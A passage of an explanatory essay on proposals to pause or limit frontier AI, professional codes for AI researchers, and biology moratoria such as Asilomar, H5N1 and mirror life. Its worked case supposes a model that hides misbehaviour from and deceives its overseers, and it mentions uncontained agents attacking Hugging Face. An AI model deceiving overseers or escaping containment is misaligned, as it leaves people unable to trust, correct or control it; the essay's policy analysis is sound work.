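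| Aguirre | Governments, through law and controls in chips | Governments agree to raise the caps | Yes, but an agreement would not prove safety |
| Statement on Superintelligence and Pro-Human AI Declaration | Presumably governments | Scientific consensus and public support | Partly, through surveys |
| Altman and Brockman | Left open | Adequate safeguards at each threshold | Not yet, because there are no agreed thresholds |
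| Amodei's waiting period | A government agency | 60 to 90 days have passed | Yes, with access inside the company |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A government agency | Safety has improved to match capability | Not yet, because he proposes no values |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | None | There is nothing to check |

The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about safety. An evaluator can confirm that 90 days have passed and an inspector can measure computing power, but a model can still be dangerous after 90 days or below a computing cap. Alignment matters most, and there is no accepted test for it.

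Surveys could settle more than they do now, but the organisers would need to fix two details in advance. One is the exact question, because support for a ban depends so much on the alternatives offered. The other is what counts as scientific consensus, which might mean, for instance, that nine in ten members of a named group put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. Even without such a definition, there is clearly no consensus today, since half of the respondents in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more.

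Lawfare describes a pause with a clearer end, designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause similar models. They all investigate and fix the problem, then resume once the model meets safety thresholds they have already defined. An outsider could check this if the tests were public, but the plan works only if the tests detect the danger.

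Amodei relies on evaluators and auditors to make his conditions verifiable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports all of this but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts a law could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A regulator's power to block training would help, but only if officials understood the evidence well enough to use it.

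### The overhang objection

A pause could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples each year. Normally, developers would build a model with four times as much computing power after one year and another with 16 times as much after two. If they stopped training large models for two years while factories kept making chips, the first new model could use 16 times as much computing power as the last one, and nobody would have had an intermediate model to study. Researchers might also have found better methods during the pause by experimenting with small models, which would make the jump larger. The unused capacity that builds up during a pause is known as an overhang.

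OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives a related reason for releasing models step by step. It argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that experience with weaker systems leaves developers with fewer situations in which they have only one chance to get things right.

The overhang is a good objection to a pause that stops only training and then ends all at once. In the example, the 16-fold model arrives after two years with or without the pause, so the pause gains no time and eliminates the intermediate model. But governments could lift the limit in stages. If they allowed a fourfold increase after two years and a 16-fold one a year later, developers could study the intermediate model, and the 16-fold model would arrive a year late. Limits on chips, such as those Yudkowsky and Soares want, would prevent much of the build-up. Companies might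 also buy fewer chips if they did not expect to be able to use them.

Amodei's proposal partly has this problem because he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Chips would accumulate while a threshold held a model back, so the agency would have to raise the threshold in small steps. The 90-day waiting period matters much less, because at the same rate of growth the available computing power would increase by only about 40% in that time.

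The value of a pause also depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late.

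### The race with China

President Trump's refusal to slow down is a serious obstacle, because most of these proposals need the American government to enforce them. But the White House has agreed to an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, so it has not rejected coordination entirely.

China's reaction to Amodei's first essay was also hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. He thinks the restrictions would make a slowdown feasible, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust his offer of cooperation.

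How long the United States could wait depends on its lead over China. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days and China did not slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. Companies could do other work during the wait, so the real loss would probably be smaller. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and that there are other ways to slow China.

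He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China also stopped.

### Rules that suit the leaders

Some critics think that Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let the leading companies write them and shut others out. He adds that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, claims that the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with financial and personal ties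 to Anthropic.

Amodei's motives don't show whether his argument is right, but the concern about auditors is reasonable, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for money or future jobs has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers.

It is less clear whether the leaders would gain overall. Small companies would be exempt, but a company trying to join the leaders would face the full cost of compliance. A capability threshold would also hold the leaders back while their rivals caught up, so Anthropic would lose part of its lead.

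### Ordinary engineering and delayed benefits

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, regards the recent incidents as engineering failures. If he is right, the attack on Hugging Face is a reason for better security and gives little support to fears of an uncontrollable superintelligence. His view weakens the case for a ban more than the case for Amodei's rules. Companies that cannot contain their agents need time to fix their engineering, whatever the agents' goals are, and other industries often respond to engineering failures with outside testing.

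Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can control it without drastic policies. If they are right, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. Some of Amodei's proposals fit that advice, since incident reports and risk assessments would produce evidence about which view is correct. A worldwide ban on advanced chips would be much harder to justify if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

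Limits also delay benefits, and the size of the loss depends on what they stop. Aguirre's plan would allow specialised medical AI and so might preserve many new treatments, whereas a ban on general AI would give up whatever only a general system could discover. Amodei takes this loss seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom's waiting rule implies that a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it reduced a 10% risk of catastrophe to less than about 7.7%.

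## What do existing codes ask of AI researchers?

Most proposals to limit AI depend on governments or companies. But professional societies and research conferences already have codes for individual researchers, who can follow them whatever their employers or governments decide. Apart from the Asilomar principles of 2017, these codes deal mainly with ordinary software and published papers, though some clauses are broad enough to cover work on superintelligence.

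### Who wrote the codes and who enforces them

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international professional society for people who work in computing. Its current code of ethics (ACM, 2018) is addressed to everyone in the field, including students, but the ACM can punish only its members. Under the procedures in force in 2022, the chair of its ethics committee decides whether to pursue a complaint and can recommend a penalty, from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. If the member disputes it, the case goes either to the ACM's council, where three-quarters of all council members must agree, or to a panel of three.

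Don Gotterbarn, who led the group that wrote the ACM's code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under its earlier 1992 code, but that "it didn't happen a lot". He said the aim now was dialogue with people and companies about the harm they might cause. Expulsion would not stop anyone's work, because nobody needs to belong to the ACM to train a model.

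The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI research, adapted the ACM code for "AI professionals" and adopted it in January 2019. Its executive council can suspend or expel members who break the code.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss rules for genetic engineering. The 23 principles cover research, ethics and long-term risks. The California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a resolution that recites them, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people as signatories. Signatories do not join an organization that could expel them, and no body hears complaints.

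Machine-learning conferences have more power over researchers, whose careers depend partly on publishing there. NeurIPS, one of the largest, adopted a code of ethics in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*). NeurIPS (2026) lists penalties that include revoking a paper's publication status and informing the authors' employers. But it describes its ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

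| Code | Whom it addresses | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2018 | All computing professionals, though only members can face penalties | Admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, suspension, expulsion |
| AAAI, 2019 | All AI professionals, though only members can face penalties | Disciplinary measures, including suspension and expulsion |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Mainly researchers and developers | Nothing |
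| NeurIPS, 2023 | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Rejection or withdrawal of a paper, a report to the employer, sanctions at later conferences |
| ICML, rules for 2026 | Authors | An ethics flag during review, with no stated penalty for failing to discuss a risk |
| ICLR, last reviewed in 2020 | All contributors, including sponsors and attendees | Rejection of the work at any point |

The last two rows cover the other leading machine-learning conferences. ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code, while ICLR's code borrows from the ACM's. The European conference ECML PKDD drafted a code modeled on ICLR's in February 2026. The codes are therefore less independent than they may appear, and a gap in an older code can easily recur in newer ones.

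Conferences can enforce a specific rule when they want to and can detect breaches. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference detected 506 reviewers who had used AI language models to write reviews after agreeing not to. It removed their reviews and rejected some of the papers they had submitted. A rule that authors should consider possible harms is much harder to enforce, because almost any paragraph on the subject complies with it.

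### Clauses that reach superintelligence

Only one Asilomar principle mentions superintelligence by name. Principle 23 would allow people to develop it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, rather than for one state or organisation. This condition covers only the developer's purpose, so a company could meet it sincerely and still lose control of what it built. The principle also doesn't specify who decides which ideals are widely shared. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

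Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous. This directly addresses the worry about an intelligence explosion, but it permits recursive self-improvement and does not define "strict".

Principle 5, on avoiding races, states that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Two companies could still compete as fast as they liked without breaking it, provided neither lowered its safety standards. Another principle states that an arms race should be avoided, but only in lethal autonomous weapons.

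The ACM and AAAI codes do not mention superintelligence, but three of their requirements apply to it. One is to avoid harm, which AAAI defines as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", a definition that includes extinction. Under the codes, anyone responsible for unintended harm must undo or reduce it as far as possible. Nobody can undo extinction, so the useful part of this requirement is the duty to consider carefully, in advance, how a decision could affect everyone.

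The ACM code also requires professionals to analyse risks and to take "extraordinary care" with machine-learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The Xconomy article quotes this last requirement.

Under the ACM code, members must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. Because careless or mistaken reports can also do harm, members should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

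### A worked case

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer belongs to both societies. Her manager asks her to start training a model meant to automate the design of its successor. The company is still testing whether its previous model, trained the same way, hides misbehaviour from its overseers. The manager says that a competitor is ahead and that the tests can finish while the new model trains.

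None of the codes clearly requires her to wait. "Extraordinary care" is a good reason to finish the tests, but the strictest wording in the risk clause is about deployment, which ordinarily doesn't include training. The clause might apply later, when the company lets the finished model design its successor, but neither society's code makes clear whether use inside a company counts as deployment. Even if it does, the company could comply by reassessing the risk frequently. Amodei's proposed law is much clearer because it covers both training and internal use.

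The researcher's best argument for waiting may be her company's own policy. AAAI requires members to follow their organisation's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason to break them. If the company has promised to complete such tests before training a more capable model, starting early would breach AAAI's code as well as the company's policy. If the company has made no such promise, or has withdrawn it, she cannot make this argument, because AAAI's rule depends on what the employer's policy requires.

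Under the Asilomar principles, she could say that an unfinished evaluation is not a strict safety measure. Her manager could reply that the company's plan to monitor the training closely and keep the model away from outside systems is strict enough. He might also argue that the model will improve its successor, not itself, although this would defeat the purpose of the principle. Principle 5 addresses the competitive pressure he mentioned, but it calls for teams to cooperate and gives no instruction for a team whose rivals refuse.

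Principle 21 helps her more, because it requires that efforts to reduce catastrophic risks be in proportion to their expected impact. If she thinks the training run has a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to human extinction, that is 80,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, which would justify much more than a few weeks of testing. But if the manager thinks the chance is zero, the principle requires nothing of him, and there is no agreed way to settle which of them is right.

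AAAI's clause on accepting assignments leaves a researcher free to refuse one, because it makes her own ethical judgment "the final guide" to whether she takes part. Neither AAAI nor ACM can save her job, though. ACM members who punish someone for reporting a suspected breach in good faith may face a complaint, but this rule doesn't cover refusals or apply to managers who aren't members.

Whether she must report the matter depends on what she has seen. An unfinished test is not in itself a sign of danger. If early results showed the previous model deceiving its overseers, she would have to tell the people in charge. If they ignored her, she might have to go further, but the AAAI code lets her disclose confidential evidence of a breach only to "appropriate authorities", which it does not name. A regulator, where one existed, would presumably qualify, but a journalist probably would not, so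 the code gives little support to a researcher who wants to warn the public.

The conference rules would matter only if the company submitted a paper about the project, by which time the training would be over. Frontier developers also now publish less at the leading conferences. NeurIPS would expect the authors to describe known or anticipated consequences and to consider whether people could use the technology to injure or kill. But its code rules out only a few kinds of research, such as work whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. A paper on automating AI research could be acceptable if it discussed the risks.

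ICML's rules leave more room to avoid the subject. They require authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, but they don't require a comprehensive discussion of risks from applying general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This model's stated purpose is to design a successor, so the authors could hardly call that application unforeseeable. They could still call a loss of control speculative, and a reviewer who agreed would let them say little about it. The exemption is sensible for a paper on faster matrix multiplication, which might contribute to almost anything. It works badly for superintelligence because researchers disagree about whether the danger is speculative.

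### The race clause since 2017

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who each lead a frontier developer, all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement contains no rule of conduct, so a company can race without breaking it, whereas the Asilomar race clause at least describes something teams should do.

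There is little sign that the clause has restrained the leading companies. The competitive pressure that Samuel Marks and Jacob Coxon described does not prove that any company has cut corners to beat a rival. But the clause also calls for active cooperation, and in September 2026, nine years after the principles appeared, Amodei was still proposing that companies agree on safety standards.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether anyone obeys the clause. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that, without transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably. Under Principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, but this applies only after the harm has happened. Researchers at one company cannot tell whether a rival has shortened its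 tests unless the rival tells them, which makes it easy to justify shortening their own.

### The case for a stronger professional code

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, thinks AI needs norms that follow researchers wherever they work. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared AI science to "a late-stage teenager" who has just discovered their powers but has not yet learned to restrain them. His main comparison was with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that biologists agreed not to use for changes that children would inherit. When a researcher later edited human embryos, colleagues shut him out of their meetings, journals would not publish him and the Chinese government imprisoned him. Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist who had lost his place in the profession because of his model.

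He also argues that a single company's code achieves little if the same bad practice continues elsewhere. In the worked case, if the researcher refuses, a competitor may still train a similar model. A norm across the profession would make it harder for any company to replace her. But AI researchers would first have to agree on what to condemn. Reich's example of unacceptable work, a model that predicts from a face whether somebody will commit a crime, is much easier to condemn than a more capable general model.

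Besides disapproval, Reich wants outside auditors and something like the boards that review medical research on people. Stanford has tried a version in which researchers must pass an ethics and society review before receiving certain AI grants. This has a clear advantage over conference review, because the panel can ask for changes before the work begins. However, it does not cover companies that pay for their own training runs, since they do not need university grants.

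Paula Boddington bases her case for professional codes on the power professionals have over other people, but she has also explained why such codes are difficult to apply to AI. In *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, an interview with Davey (2017), she said that codes rest on the assumption that professionals have adequate control over what they make. An engineer whose building collapses cannot excuse herself by saying she did not know it would fall, because her profession expects her to calculate that beforehand. AI developers often cannot explain how their systems reach decisions, so they could honestly say they did not foresee a failure.

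Boddington answers that developers who cannot guarantee control should at least be open about what they know, what they do not know and what the risks are. The company in the worked case would therefore have to announce that it had started training before its tests were complete. This standard is more demanding than the existing codes, and it would let other people object in time. But disclosure is a weak substitute for control when those people cannot avoid the risk. Warning the neighbours does not entitle an engineer to put up a building of unknown strength, and Boddington's comparison seems to support the same rule for a superintelligence.

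Some scientists would go further and have AI researchers swear an oath, as some doctors do. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) quotes Nikolas Siafakas of the University of Crete, who wants a single universal oath because it would give AI scientists common values. John Nosta, a member of Google's health advisory board, calls the idea more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution and points out that societies manage fire through legislation and insurance. An oath would probably mean most to people who already shared its values, but it could still help them refuse an order, because citing a duty that all their colleagues have accepted is easier than citing a personal objection.

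### Principles without a profession

The best-known criticism of such codes comes from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt. Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) summarises his starting point, which is that the principles people propose for AI closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI development lacks four things that help those principles work in medicine:

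- common aims and fiduciary duties, which are duties to put another person's interests first;
- a professional history and established norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
- strong legal and professional accountability.

The worked case lacks all four. A doctor and a hospital are both meant to serve the patient, but the researcher's company also has to satisfy investors, and the people who bear the risk are not its clients. The researcher has no body of past decisions she can use to judge which measures count as "strict". There is no accepted method for showing that the new model is aligned. The worst penalty her professional societies could impose is expulsion.

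Other critics put more weight on enforcement. Thilo Hagendorff, who compared 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2020, objected that ethics has no enforcement mechanism, and cited an experiment in which the ACM code made no significant difference to programmers' decisions. Luke Munn went further in 2022 and called AI ethics principles useless. He considers them too contested to apply, cut off from an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics, and ineffective because breaking them has no consequences. His argument mainly concerns the racial, social and environmental damage that AI does now, but vague wording and weak penalties are just as much of a problem for rules about superintelligence.

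The codes give a researcher some grounds to refuse work, and ICML has shown that an AI conference can detect and punish misconduct on a large scale, so "useless" is too strong. Mittelstadt makes the more modest claim that principles are not enough by themselves, and medical history supports him. As D'Agostino notes, the Hippocratic oath did not prevent Nazi doctors from experimenting on prisoners, or American researchers from withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee.

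Reich could reply that most of what Mittelstadt finds missing is missing because the field is young. Norms develop with time, and governments can create licences and penalties. A common aim is harder to supply, because AI researchers disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. A code that all of them could sign would have to leave that question open, which may be why existing codes rely on words such as "strict" and "appropriate". Researchers might still agree on something narrower, such as a rule that a company must finish a named set of tests before it starts training a model meant to design its own successor. Colleagues could easily see whether a company had broken such a rule, even if they disagreed about superintelligence.

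## How well did biologists' self-imposed rules hold?

Biologists have several times agreed not to do a particular kind of experiment, and AI researchers might be able to accept a similarly narrow rule. Biologists did this for recombinant DNA in 1974, bird flu in 2012 and heritable changes to human genes in 2015. Since 2024, many have wanted to do the same for mirror life, which nobody has created yet. One of these agreements failed badly. The others have held so far or held until the scientists themselves ended them, partly because they lost little by stopping the experiments.

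### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They could put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. By 1974 they had made bacterial DNA with new combinations of antibiotic resistance and copied frog DNA inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Both examples appear in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the open letter that began the moratorium. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread a new disease.

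The biochemist Paul Berg had drafted the letter with a small group of colleagues who met at MIT in April 1974. They asked for a halt until an international conference could assess the hazards, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the halt covered only the experiments the group thought most dangerous, those that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested and the letter threatened no penalty, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". A breach would have been hard to hide for long, because biologists build their careers on published results.

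In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

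The biologists had lost about seven months of work by waiting. As the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledges, the new methods had no practical application yet, so the pause didn't force any company to withdraw a product or deprive any patient of a treatment.

The conference's guidelines became the model for those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. NIH, the main American funder of medical research, issued its rules in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, so in about two years a promise among scientists became a rule with a penalty. In 1980 the American doctor Martin Cline treated two patients abroad with cells carrying recombinant DNA, without his university's approval, and NIH took away part of his funding.

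People call Asilomar a success because scientists raised the alarm before any known accident, kept to the halt and then wrote rules that let the research continue. It is good evidence that scientists can comply with a short, specific moratorium, but weaker evidence that such restraint prevents disasters, because there may have been none to prevent. Most of the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

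Critics object to how much the meeting left out. A few lawyers and journalists attended, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held its own hearings and called for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments there.

The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Berg's group had asked everyone to stop that kind of work. Even if the moratorium was "universally observed" among scientists who published their work, that would not show whether those who didn't publish observed it.

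Commercial research was a third omission. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, and the NIH rules did not bind companies that took no federal money. Companies generally said they would follow the rules anyway. Unlike the NIH rules, the Asilomar AI Principles have no funder to enforce them.

### Viruses made more dangerous

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills a large share of those it infects. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a deadly pandemic (WGBH, *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research*, 2013). In January 2012, leading flu researchers paused such work for 60 days in response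 to the public outcry.

The pause lasted a year. It bound only the scientists who had joined it, and they decided when it would end. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 of them endorsed a letter in favour of resuming work in countries that had addressed the safety issues. In Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*, Richard Webby, a virologist who took part, said the need for the moratorium had passed because "there has been a lot of discussion". That is a weaker reason, since discussion doesn't make an experiment safer.

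Obeying the pause also meant delaying research that might have saved lives, a problem that recombinant DNA researchers had not faced to the same degree. Kawaoka thought that knowing how bird viruses adapt to mammals would improve surveillance and vaccines, and told reporters that "the greater risk is not doing research". Bostrom makes a similar argument about people who die while the world waits for superintelligence. The strength of both arguments depends on whether the research would prevent those deaths and whether a safer method could do the same.

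The scientists had shown that they could stop for a year, but they had not settled which experiments anyone should do. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, which covers experiments that could make those viruses more harmful or contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review proposals individually instead.

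A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The officials missed the deadline by almost 11 months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that they had no practical reason to miss it.

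The U.S. government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy is instead based on what an experiment could lead to. It names seven outcomes, including a pathogen that spreads more easily, resists treatment or infects new species. An experiment counts as dangerous if it is intended to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of these outcomes and could also seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund such experiments.

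The policy is much more specific about enforcement than any of the AI codes for researchers:

- Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work meets the definition.
- An independent body reviews borderline projects and can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless.
- A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.
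- A breach can cost a scientist or institution its current grants and up to five years of federal funding for life sciences.

If only the random audit could catch a false statement, the chance of detection would be at most one in four, so the penalty would deter a laboratory only if it were more than four times as large as the gain from lying. Five years without federal money would probably be a large enough penalty for a university that depends on grants, but it means little to a company that has never applied for one. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though not doing so may count against them if they apply later. The government accepts that it would need a new law to stop such research everywhere.

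The definition also leaves a lot to judgment. A project needs independent review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and the scientist applying for the grant makes the first assessment. Some outside experts doubt the new oversight is necessary. One told Infection Control Today (2026) that existing safeguards already supported safe science, and asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

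### He Jiankui and the gene-edited children

In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. A 2017 report by the US National Academies was slightly more permissive, saying that clinical trials might be acceptable in future, under strict oversight, to prevent a serious disease when there was no reasonable alternative. Neither statement named a penalty or assigned anyone to watch for breaches.

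He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV. His project met neither set of conditions. Fertility clinics already had ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child, and there was no broad agreement that editing embryos was acceptable. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that a court found he had forged ethics review documents and recruited couples affected by HIV. Two women became pregnant, and three children were born.

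He revealed the first births himself in a November 2018 YouTube video, described in DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019). A journalist had just found the trial in a public registry. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none had made them public. The only formal check was ethics review, and he got around it with forged papers. Any safety rule that relies on documents from the person or company it is meant to restrain could fail in the same way.

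The announcement caused an outcry and an immediate official investigation, according to *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019). In December 2019 the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court also convicted two colleagues. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* adds that he received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

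Rob Reich uses the case to show that biologists have norms that AI researchers lack. But a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, and the scientists' statements had no part in the sentence. The case is better evidence that a state can punish a breach than that a professional norm can prevent one. The norm did help people recognise his actions as a scandal, which probably made punishment more likely.

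China closed the gap in its law in March 2021, when implanting a gene-edited embryo became a crime in itself, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The World Health Organization (WHO) published recommendations on oversight the same year, including ways to report unethical research. In 2023 the organisers of a third international summit said heritable editing was still unacceptable, so the research community kept its position after the breach. But countries without such a law still rely on the same kind of statement that failed in 2018.

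### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot turn an ordinary bacterium into one by small steps, but scientists might eventually build one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or respond only weakly. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could feed on nutrients that have no left or right form, which are common in nature and inside animals. In the worst case, it could spread through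 many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

Some of the authors had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström and Klotz want to do for AI.

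The authors also rejected the idea of building a safe version. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that needed a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and other people could remove the safeguard fairly easily. The authors therefore recommended that funders not pay for attempts to create mirror bacteria, that governments not permit such attempts, and that nobody make a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins.

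Earlier warnings alone had achieved little. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that a group of scientists raised the same concern in *Science* in 1992. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation nevertheless gave $4 million to a team that planned to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. In 2024, by contrast, specialists in the field published a 299-page technical analysis and gave up one of their own goals.

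The projects that these funders supported have since shrunk or ended. The authors of the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus likewise reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be doing so. Governments and international bodies have taken several steps:

- Participants at a 2025 conference called Spirit of Asilomar declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.
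- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", in a brief that UNU, the United Nations University, has published.
- In July 2026, the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in the gain-of-function research it will not fund.

Despite this broad agreement about the goal, no globally binding ban exists, and many of the restrictions do not apply to private funding, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Some of the scientists who issued the warning wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined bad actor once the technology was feasible. Sana Zakaria, who works on the subject at the research institute RAND Europe, told Ireland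 that many scientists and officials at first expected self-regulation to be enough. Many of the experts changed their minds after her team took them through plausible scenarios.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the steps before a living mirror organism. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins, could produce such molecules more easily, but it would also bring mirror life much closer. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider making one a red line. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made one, but he told Ireland he could accept it if it were never put into a cell. The Straits Times suggests closer scrutiny at each stage instead of a single red line, which resembles the rising thresholds Altman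 and Brockman propose for AI.

The danger is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria would escape immune systems is less clear. Researchers can investigate both questions using mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces, but this method cannot confirm whether a mirror bacterium would outcompete natural ones in the wild.

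*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November 2026, estimated that mirror life was perhaps ten to 30 years away. Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model, more capable than any then in existence, could make a mirror bacterium possible considerably sooner. Restraint in biology may therefore depend partly on what AI developers do.

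### Why restraint was easier for biologists

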